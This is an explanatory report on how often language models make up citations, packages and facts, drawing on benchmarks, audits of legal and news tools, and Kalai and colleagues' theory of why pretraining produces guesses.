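The test has 950 starting questions, with 250 each in law, medicine and research and 200 in coding. Of the legal questions, 200 come from an existing set used to test legal research tools, and the other 50 imitate past California bar exams. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the medical questions from published clinical guidelines and the research questions from abstracts of scientific papers. Half of those papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30. All the guidelines and papers date from 2023 or earlier, so every model could have seen them in training. Specialists reviewed the questions.

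Many of the questions are about well-known subjects. One is about how survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, deals with cases where the event hasn't happened by the end of the study. Statistics textbooks cover this, but a model also has to name a source for each claim and describe the source's contents correctly.

After the model answers, a second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, then does the same again after the next answer, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. The grader then checks the answers in law, medicine and research as follows:

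1. It extracts the claims that have a citation attached. The researchers draw up to five of these at random from each answer.
2. It searches for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and opens the most promising web pages and PDFs.
3. It picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

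To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of these three fields. With three answers to each question and five claims from each answer, that still gives up to 1,500 claims per model in each field.

### How far to trust the grader

The grader is a language model, a reasoning version of GPT-5-mini. Fan and colleagues checked both it and SAFE against the same two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours on ten research answers. The grader agreed with the students on whether the source existed as cited for 97% of claims, and on whether the source supported the claim for 88%. It also found every claim the students found, and only one of the 128 claims it extracted should have been left out.

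In law, a third person reviewed 100 of the grader's decisions and agreed with 94% of those about references and 86% of those about content. Seeing the grader's verdicts may have encouraged this person to agree. Fan and colleagues report no similar check for medicine or code.

Some disagreements arose because the grader was too strict. One answer cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the idea that struggle helps students learn, and added some questions that a physics teacher might ask. The students accepted the claim, but the grader rejected it because the questions aren't in the book. The grader also rejected a reference because it gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645.

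The grader also made the opposite mistake, accepting a citation that didn't support the model's claim. The model cited a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on puns in brand names, but the human reviewer found no such rule in the court's opinion.

If the grader had wrongly rejected the claim in every disagreement about content, the true failure rates would be about 12 percentage points lower, and Opus 4.5 with search would fail on about 18% of claims instead of 30%. The actual correction is probably smaller, because the grader also wrongly accepted some claims.

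A true claim fails this test if the cited source doesn't fully support it. In OpenAI's LongFact tests, which found about 1% of GPT-5's claims false, the grader could accept support from anywhere on the web. The stricter standard is reasonable for professional work, because a lawyer can't use a correct statement of the law with a citation that doesn't support it. But the failure rates are much higher than the share of claims that would misinform someone.

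### Newer models and larger models

The table shows hallucination rates for some of the main models. The rates for law, research and medicine are per claim. For code they are per response, because the grader marks a whole answer as a failure if it finds one error.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 64.8% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 41.2% |
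| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |

GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than GPT-5 in all four fields, with or without reasoning, and its average hallucination rate was 17% to 18% lower. OpenAI released the two models only four months apart. GPT-5.2's training data extend 11 months further, but that probably made little difference because the questions draw mostly on older material.

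The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the simulated user bases its follow-up questions on each model's answers. A model that gives more detail may therefore get more detailed questions. But all the models start with the same questions, and GPT-5.2's lead is consistent enough that differences in the follow-up questions are unlikely to explain it.

Larger models also hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same company. The average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. For Anthropic's models, it fell from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. The four Chinese models and settings tested, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, averaged between 75% and 81%.

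Without search, even the best models failed on roughly three-quarters of their claims in research and medicine. They did much better in law, possibly because bar exam questions rely on rules and leading cases that many texts describe, whereas the details of a particular paper or guideline may appear only in that document.

Without search, models have to cite documents from memory, which is a rather artificial task. The tests with search are closer to how people use these products, and in them the better model depends on the field. In research and medicine, Opus 4.5 had a much lower rate than GPT-5.2. In code, GPT-5.2's rate was about half that of Opus.

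Search didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law was two points higher with search than without it, and Opus's rate in code was three points higher. Differences this small could be due to chance. In medicine, by contrast, search lowered Opus's rate by 56 points.

Even at the lowest of these claim-level rates, few long answers would be free of errors. If 30% of claims fail and the errors are independent, an answer with five cited claims has about a one-in-six chance of having no errors.

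### Real sources that do not support the claim

A claim can fail because its reference is wrong (a reference failure) or because a correctly cited source doesn't support it (a content failure). Fan and colleagues report that content failures are far more common. But under their grading rules, a claim with a bad reference generally counts as a content failure too, which exaggerates the difference.

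Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate separates the two. The next table does this for the research questions.

| Model | Reference wrong or not found | Source correctly cited, claim unsupported | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
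| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Without search, Opus 4.5 cited real sources for claims they didn't contain only slightly more often than it gave bad references. With search, these unsupported claims were three times as common as bad references for Opus 4.5 and seven times as common for GPT-5.2. A bad reference can be a real paper with the wrong page number or year, so invented sources are rarer than these figures suggest.

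Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved Opus's unsupported claims with correct references, but the share of such claims barely changed for GPT-5.2, from about 47% of its claims without search to 46% with it.

As search makes references more accurate, checking the titles catches a smaller share of the errors, and readers have to open the sources to find the rest.

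Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how often information appears in training data. Many web pages mention a well-known paper's title, but the details of its methods and results may appear only in the full text. A model can therefore learn that a paper exists and still guess at its contents, as it does with other rare facts.

Search should solve this problem if the model reads the source, but the model often can't, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs. The models in the test could not open PDFs directly from the links in their search results. GPT-5.2 may have found the right paper but described it from the title, the abstract or a search extract.

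Claude Opus also cited far more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap between them. If so, part of Opus's lead comes from citing pages that are easier to read and check. This makes its answers more reliable but may make them less useful to a researcher who needs the original study.

### Errors that return later in a conversation

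In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first answer to later ones. Before each new answer, a model reads the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes, so it can treat a false citation as real and use it again.

Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared in later answers to the research questions.

| Model | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
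|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 152 | 19 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 gave fewer incorrect references than GPT-5 at the start of a conversation but repeated more of them as the conversation continued.

These counts show that models reuse their mistakes, but not that this is the main reason for the rising rates, since most incorrect references never reappeared. Follow-up questions may also be harder, because the simulated user has instructions to ask something specific that builds on the previous answer. Researchers could separate the two causes by correcting the errors in the first answer and then asking the same follow-up question. For now, starting a new conversation is an easy precaution for someone who has spotted a false citation.

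### Invented packages and functions in code

The coding questions cover four programming languages: Python, R, Scala and Elixir. Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the grader instead looks for three kinds of invention:

- **Installation:** a command to install a package that doesn't exist, or a version of it that doesn't exist. The fictional "pandas-pro" is one example, modelled on pandas, a real Python package for handling data.
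- **Import:** a line that loads a package or a component of a package that doesn't exist.
- **Function call:** a call to a function that doesn't exist, or to a real function with an invented option.

Packages are collections of ready-made code that programmers download. An invented package name usually just produces an error message, but an attacker could publish harmful code under that name and wait for people to install it.

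GPT-5.2's rate of 36.8% in code is the share of answers with at least one error of any kind, not just invented packages. Function-call errors were more common than the other two kinds, so many of those answers would have used real packages incorrectly.

Some of the questions also make a model more likely to invent answers. One asks for five Scala libraries that use a particular method to keep a group of computers synchronised. If a model can name only three real ones, it has to either list fewer than five or make up the rest.

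| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5, reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 28.7% | 34.7% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 11.3% |
| R | 47.3% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% |
| Scala | 63.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Elixir | 62.0% | 48.7% | 44.0% | 35.0% | 18.0% |

Models made the fewest errors in Python, which is much more widely used than Elixir or Scala and so appears in far more training text. GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 in every language, and improved most in the two where GPT-5 had done worst.

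Reasoning reduced errors in the other three languages but raised the error rate in Python, by six points for GPT-5 and seven for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's reasoning model also did worse in Python than its non-reasoning counterpart, by 11 points. With about 150 answers per language, any one of these differences could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all three. Reasoning may raise the rate partly because it leads models to write more code, and a single error makes the whole answer fail.

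In code, unlike the other fields, error rates fell over the course of a conversation. Fan and colleagues found that conversations usually began with a broad request to build something, then narrowed to a particular function or problem. A narrow request gives the model less to make up, and by then the conversation already contains much of the code it needs. This suggests programmers may get more reliable code by asking for small pieces.

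### More reasoning effort

Turning reasoning on lowered the average rate by seven points for GPT-5 and five points for GPT-5.2. Most of GPT-5.2's gain came from law, where its rate fell by 13 points. In medicine, it did slightly worse with reasoning than without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model was no better than its ordinary one, with averages of 76.8% and 75.8%.

Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions, without search.

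| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, hallucination rate | GPT-5.2, different sources cited | Opus 4.5, hallucination rate | Opus 4.5, different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 647 | – | – |
| Low | 28.8% | 798 | 46.2% | 734 |
| Medium | 33.5% | 882 | 44.7% | 895 |
| High | 25.7% | 920 | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Even a little reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate. With more reasoning, its rate rose at the medium setting and fell again at the high one, while Opus's hardly changed. Both models also cited more sources as they reasoned longer, which may have offset some of the benefit.

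The rise at GPT-5.2's medium setting may not be real. Fan and colleagues ran another model, GLM-4.7, at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Its rate in law was 67.7%, 64.6% and 69.4%, with no consistent trend. So the rate in one field can differ by about five points without any clear cause. The averages across all four fields varied much less, from 77.1% to 77.5%.

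Those runs also test the common advice to lower the temperature to reduce hallucinations. Lowering it made almost no difference to GLM-4.7 or to Opus 4.5, whose average was 60.0% at the lowest setting and 59.6% at a higher one.

### Rare sources and invented ones

High failure rates could mean that models make things up freely, or that they only partly know the sources they cite. To investigate, Fan and colleagues wrote a separate set of 350 short questions. Some were about details of real but little-known works, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6* by the artist Abir Karmakar, or who wrote a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Others were about the same details of artworks and papers that don't exist.

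Models hallucinated more about the rare items than about the invented ones, for which they were more likely to abstain. Fan and colleagues propose that rare titles appear in the training data just enough for a model to recognise them without knowing the details, whereas invented titles don't appear at all. A guess about a rare item also has some chance of being right.

This is compatible with GPT-4o's high rate on the mixed scientific and medical names in Bang and colleagues' test. Those names could seem faintly familiar, but an invented artwork by an invented artist does not. How familiar a name seems may therefore predict a false answer better than whether the thing exists.

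It would also explain why long answers with citations are so difficult. A model that cites a real paper from memory has usually learned only some of the details. The models abstained much less in long answers than on the short questions, perhaps because a model can continue a long answer without revealing that it lacks some of the information.

GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without it, especially on rare items, while DeepSeek's models abstained less with reasoning. Reasoning seems to have helped at least GPT-5.2 detect gaps in its knowledge.

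### Comparisons with GPT-4-class models

All the models in Fan and colleagues' test came out between August and December 2025, so the results don't show how much models have improved at long cited answers since GPT-4. OpenAI tested both GPT-4o and GPT-5 on long answers without search, but it did not test citations.

Results from older studies of references can't be compared directly with newer ones. Opus 4.5 without search had a bad reference for 39% of its claims about research, more than twice the share of works that GPT-4 invented in Walters and Wilder's student-style papers. But the newer test also counts a real work cited with the wrong page number as a bad reference, and it draws its research questions from scientific papers, so the higher figure doesn't show that references have become less reliable.

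Rates can also be far higher on specialised subjects. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* describes a study of OpenScholar, a system that writes literature reviews using 45 million scientific papers. The study found that other language models produced plausible reference lists in which 78% to 98% of the titles were invented, with the worst rates in biomedicine. When those models did cite real papers, the abstracts mostly did not support the claims.

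Checking against abstracts is harsher than checking against full papers, because an abstract leaves out most of what a paper reports. But the result points to the same two problems seen in the newer test, where models without search often gave bad references and misdescribed real sources even more often.

Counts of court filings that cite invented cases can't show whether models have improved. They depend on how many lawyers use chatbots, how many check the citations, and how often a judge or opposing lawyer notices a false one. The counts could rise even if every model became more accurate, because more lawyers were using them. They would also miss many filings that cite a real case for something the court never held.

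## Do web search and supplied documents remove the errors?

Web search removes most errors on short factual questions, but many remain in legal research and news answers. Even when the prompt contains the right document, models sometimes add claims that aren't in it.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Models with search use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search system first picks out documents that seem relevant, usually because their text is similar to the question. It then puts passages from them into the prompt, and the model uses those passages to write its answer. For example, if a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can copy the year from a passage in the prompt instead of relying on what it retained from training.

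Retrieval can fail at four points. The examples below come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, 2025), a study of news answers.

1. The search finds the wrong source. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal trials, the legal tool Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined moral turpitude, an unrelated term.
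2. The source is unreliable or out of date. Microsoft's Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006.
3. The model misreads the source. Westlaw's legal tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited was describing an announcement by the defendant.
4. The model adds something that isn't in the source. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the search tool Perplexity quoted a trade union and the city council in words that do not appear in the articles it cited.

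One answer can contain several of these failures. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it named *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but a different judge wrote the opinion, and almost no later case has cited it. The search probably matched the judge's first name to the surname of a party in the case.

### Short factual questions

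Search comes closest to removing errors on SimpleQA. According to Fan and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o with search answers 90% of the questions correctly, not far below the 95.1% that GPT-5's reasoning model gets with search. About 3% of the reference answers are faulty, which explains some of the remaining errors.

SimpleQA suits search unusually well because the model mainly needs to find the right page and copy a name or date from it. The questions and reference answers are also public, so a search could in principle return the answers themselves.

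### Legal research tools

Legal questions are a harder test because the right document may be difficult to recognise. A court opinion can match the wording of a question and still come from the wrong state, or a later court may have overruled it. Companies nevertheless marketed retrieval as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

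Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024, and to GPT-4 Turbo without search. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. The set included bar exam questions, questions about recent changes in the law, questions with false premises, and questions about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

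People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citation for its main claims. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
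|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated less overall mostly because it left questions unanswered. It did so because it searched only a library of articles by the company's own lawyers.

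The comparison with Westlaw is especially useful because Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so the main difference was the legal database. It is still imperfect, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it answer more questions. Westlaw's answers were also longer than those of Lexis+ AI, averaging 350 words compared with 219, which probably raised Westlaw's hallucination rate.

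Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the retrieved documents looked relevant. In one answer, the tool wrote that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. A better search engine would have prevented few of these reasoning errors, but a model that read the documents more accurately could have prevented many.

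The tools were most accurate on questions that contained a false premise, and Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user's mistake.

These results are from 2024, and the companies have since updated their products. Newer general-purpose models with web search still make errors, however. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the 2024 study, and about a third of the cited claims failed for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This rate is per claim, so it doesn't show whether the newer models did better or worse than the 2024 tools.

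### News questions

News is difficult for search because facts change while old articles stay online. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

The EBU found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure is much broader than a hallucination rate because it includes missing context and answers with no sources. The closest equivalent is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, where the four assistants were nearly equal, at 18% to 22%. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers overall and 72% of Gemini's.

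The prompts may have added to the sourcing problems, because they asked each assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. ChatGPT, for example, cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, to support a claim about the pope. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because they worry that assistants draw readers away from publishers. But many of the errors are beyond dispute. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

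The questions that caused the most trouble involved changing facts. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of the answers it tested that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. Gemini and Copilot improved, but ChatGPT did not. ChatGPT used GPT-4o both times, so its results don't show whether GPT-4o's successors handle news better.

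### Fewer refusals and more false claims

NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat false stories circulating in the news. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The last two rows of the table are calculated from its figures.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
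| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Error rate on attempts | 26% | 35% |

False answers nearly doubled, but correct ones also became more common because the chatbots no longer declined to answer. If they had still been wrong on 26% of the questions they attempted, answering every question would have raised the share of false answers from 18% to 26%. That accounts for about half of the increase, and a higher error rate on attempted questions accounts for the rest. The questions that chatbots declined in 2024 may have been harder than the others, in which case answering every question accounts for more of the increase.

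NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Earlier chatbots often responded that their training data ended before the event, while the newer ones searched for it and sometimes found propaganda. This is plausible, but NewsGuard did not compare the same chatbots with search on and off.

The results also vary widely from month to month. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the leading chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, 15 points less than in August. Most of the apparent one-year increase could therefore have appeared in a single month. Individual chatbots differed even more. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. Perplexity repeated 47% of false claims, after rejecting all of them a year earlier.

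Later tests don't show a clear trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, but that round used only ten false claims.

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots in July 2026 for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Half of the questions were neutral, and half assumed that the story was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

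Overall, the chatbots fully debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted mixed answers as failures, including one in which Meta AI repeated a false story and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. The chatbots left a story completely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, and the AI summaries at the top of search results did so most often.

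Chatbots differed in how they handled the same propaganda on the web. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate 2026 audit by NewsGuard, DeepSeek answered a similar question with a figure from Russian state media, and Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets.

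Models can give inaccurate answers even when an accurate article is available online. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated misinformation both before and after it published corrections.

### Google's AI Overviews

Many people read generated answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) split these summaries into single claims and checked each one against the full text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11% of the claims, including 7% that appeared on none of the pages and 2.7% that the pages directly contradicted.

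Even the 11% may be too high. The researchers did not collect the text of user-generated pages. If those pages supported every claim that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Many claims about the weather also failed only because the cited forecast had changed by the time the researchers saved it.

Medical summaries did much worse in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which examined 3,474 of them. An automatic checker judged that the cited pages supported only 47% of the statements it could check. People were less strict than the checker, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements in the summaries were factual claims with no citation. Readers often couldn't confirm the medical advice by opening the link, but this doesn't mean that almost half of it was wrong.

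### Summaries of a supplied document

Closed-domain tests give the model the document, so it does not have to search. The best known is Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, which uses the company's own detection model as the grader. Vectara has a commercial interest in the results because it sells retrieval systems and software for detecting and correcting hallucinations.

On the older version of the leaderboard, models summarised 1,000 articles, and the hallucination rate was the share of summaries that the detector flagged. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives these rates for OpenAI's models:

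| Model | Summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.49% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.8% |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by about four summaries in 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 was already so good at this task that the test could hardly show any later improvement.

Vectara replaced the test in late 2025 because the leading models' scores had bunched together. The new version has more than 7,700 articles, up to 32,000 tokens long, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, including a technical manual on how a chip's pin settings determine the way it starts up. In the prompt, Vectara tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length.

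Rates on the new test are much higher. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all hallucinated in more than 10% of their summaries, and Gemini 3 Pro in 13.6%. The lowest rate was 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. By March 2026, the rates were 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post. GPT-5's rate rose from 1.4% to over 10% because the test changed, not because the model got worse.

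Vectara's announcement doesn't explain why some of the strongest models do badly. They may be adding background knowledge or drawing conclusions that the article leaves unstated, which the prompt forbids even when the additions are true. Longer summaries could also raise a model's rate, because the detector gives one verdict on the whole summary. Reasoning alone is an unlikely explanation, since a reasoning model had the lowest rate of the OpenAI models on the older test.

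Fan and colleagues object that results on tests like this depend heavily on whether a model follows the instruction to use only the supplied text, so the tests may not measure its tendency to make things up. The objection is fair if the leaderboard is used to rank models for general reliability. It matters less to someone summarising a contract, who needs the summary to contain only what the contract says.

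The grader is another source of doubt. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers acknowledge the limitations of current hallucination detectors. They propose a different grader, FaithJudge, a language model that works from examples of hallucinations labelled by people.

FACTS Grounding, a test from Google DeepMind, also checks whether answers stick to a supplied document. In early scores quoted by Lenz, a claim-checking site, the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 83.6%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash with 82.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 80.0%. These scores mean failure rates of 16% to 20%, which are closer to the rates on Vectara's new test than on its old one. In both cases, a smaller model matched or beat a larger one from the same company. The scores are for models from 2024, so they don't show whether later models keep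 to a document better.

### Search or a better model?

For short factual questions, most of the improvement users see comes from search. In OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA without search, GPT-5's reasoning model scored only 11 points higher than GPT-4o. Search added about 46 points to GPT-4o's score and 40 to GPT-5's. Moving from GPT-4o without search to GPT-5 with it therefore adds about 51 points, and search accounts for roughly 80% to 90% of that gain, depending on which change is counted first. The split is approximate because the figures come from different test runs and OpenAI adapted the searching version of GPT-4o for the task.

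The model matters more in longer answers. In OpenAI's biography tests, GPT-5's reasoning model made fewer false claims without search than o3 did with it. When both models had access to search on ChatGPT-style prompts, GPT-5's reasoning model gave less than a quarter as many answers with a major error as GPT-4o. Access to search can't explain that difference, although GPT-5 may have chosen better sources or read them more accurately.

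## Why do false answers persist as models improve?

Newer models know more and can search the web, but they still often guess when they lack an answer. The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining produces plausible guesses about facts a model never learned, and that developers then compare models using tests that reward guessing. They prove the claim about pretraining mathematically, but the claim about tests is harder to check because it concerns how developers behave.

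Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports a similar failure in later models. In November 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what the obscure acronym "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer.

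### Producing true statements and recognising them

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, to show that a model would produce false statements even then. It uses a large set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error. For one person's birthday, the correct date and "I don't know" are valid, and the other 364 dates are errors.

Kalai and colleagues then turn the language model into a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid ones and errors:

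1. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random.
2. They look at the probability that the model gives each statement. If it is higher than 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors, the classifier labels the statement valid. Otherwise it labels it an error.
3. The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate.

The main result links this rate to the share of the model's own output that is false:

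**false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ errors) − miscalibration**

If the classifier mislabels 10% of the test, the false share of the model's output is at least 20% minus the two corrections. The first correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. The second is miscalibration, which here means only the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/*E* threshold and the share of the training text that does.

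The factor of two comes from how the test mixes statements. Errors fill half of the test evenly, so each one makes up 1/(2*E*) of it. If the classifier labels an error valid, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice the error's share of the test. The classifier can also label a valid statement an error because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model puts as much of its output below the 1/*E* threshold as the training text does. Valid statements can account for only a little of that output, so most of it goes to errors.

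Pretraining tends to make miscalibration small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much probability in total, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce them. This doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time or on a particular neural network design.

A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes a false statement, but it doesn't refute the theorem, as Horokh and Rizzo (2026) show in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. Suppose 10% of the training text is "I don't know". The classifier then mislabels the other 90% of the valid statements, which make up 45% of the test, and doubling this gives 90%. But all of the model's output is above the threshold, compared with only 10% of the training text, so its miscalibration is also 90 points. Subtracting this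 leaves a bound of zero. The model avoids errors by failing at the task of pretraining, which is to match the training text.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem's best-known consequence concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

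The number of facts that appear only once in a text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model doesn't necessarily get the facts seen once wrong. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears nowhere else. So many single mentions suggest that new people are still turning up often, and the chance that the next mention would be of someone new is about 20%. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so it can only guess.

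The full bound also subtracts terms for the number of possible wrong answers and the size of the training sample. For birthdays, these terms total about one percentage point with a billion training examples, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 19% before subtracting any miscalibration. With a million examples they total more than 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models have an error rate no higher than roughly the share of facts seen once, so the estimate is close to the lowest rate a calibrated model can achieve.

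The result rests on several assumptions:

- The training text is free of errors.
- The answers are random, so that one person's birthday gives no clue to another's.
- Each question has one right answer and one way of writing it.
- Users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training text.
- The model is calibrated and has had no training after pretraining.

Kalai and colleagues expect more false output if the text contains errors, if there are several ways to write a fact, or if users ask different kinds of questions. The assumption of randomness overstates false output, because many real facts are partly predictable, as when a person's name suggests a nationality. The last assumption matters most for commercial products, since every chatbot has had further training that can teach it to abstain.

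Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple language models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose half as fast as the 20% example suggests, which is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose.

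They also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5%. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations of fine-tuned language models. The experiments support the theory in a controlled setting. Nobody has published the share of facts that appear only once in the training text of GPT-4 or its successors, so the theory can't predict those models' hallucination rates.

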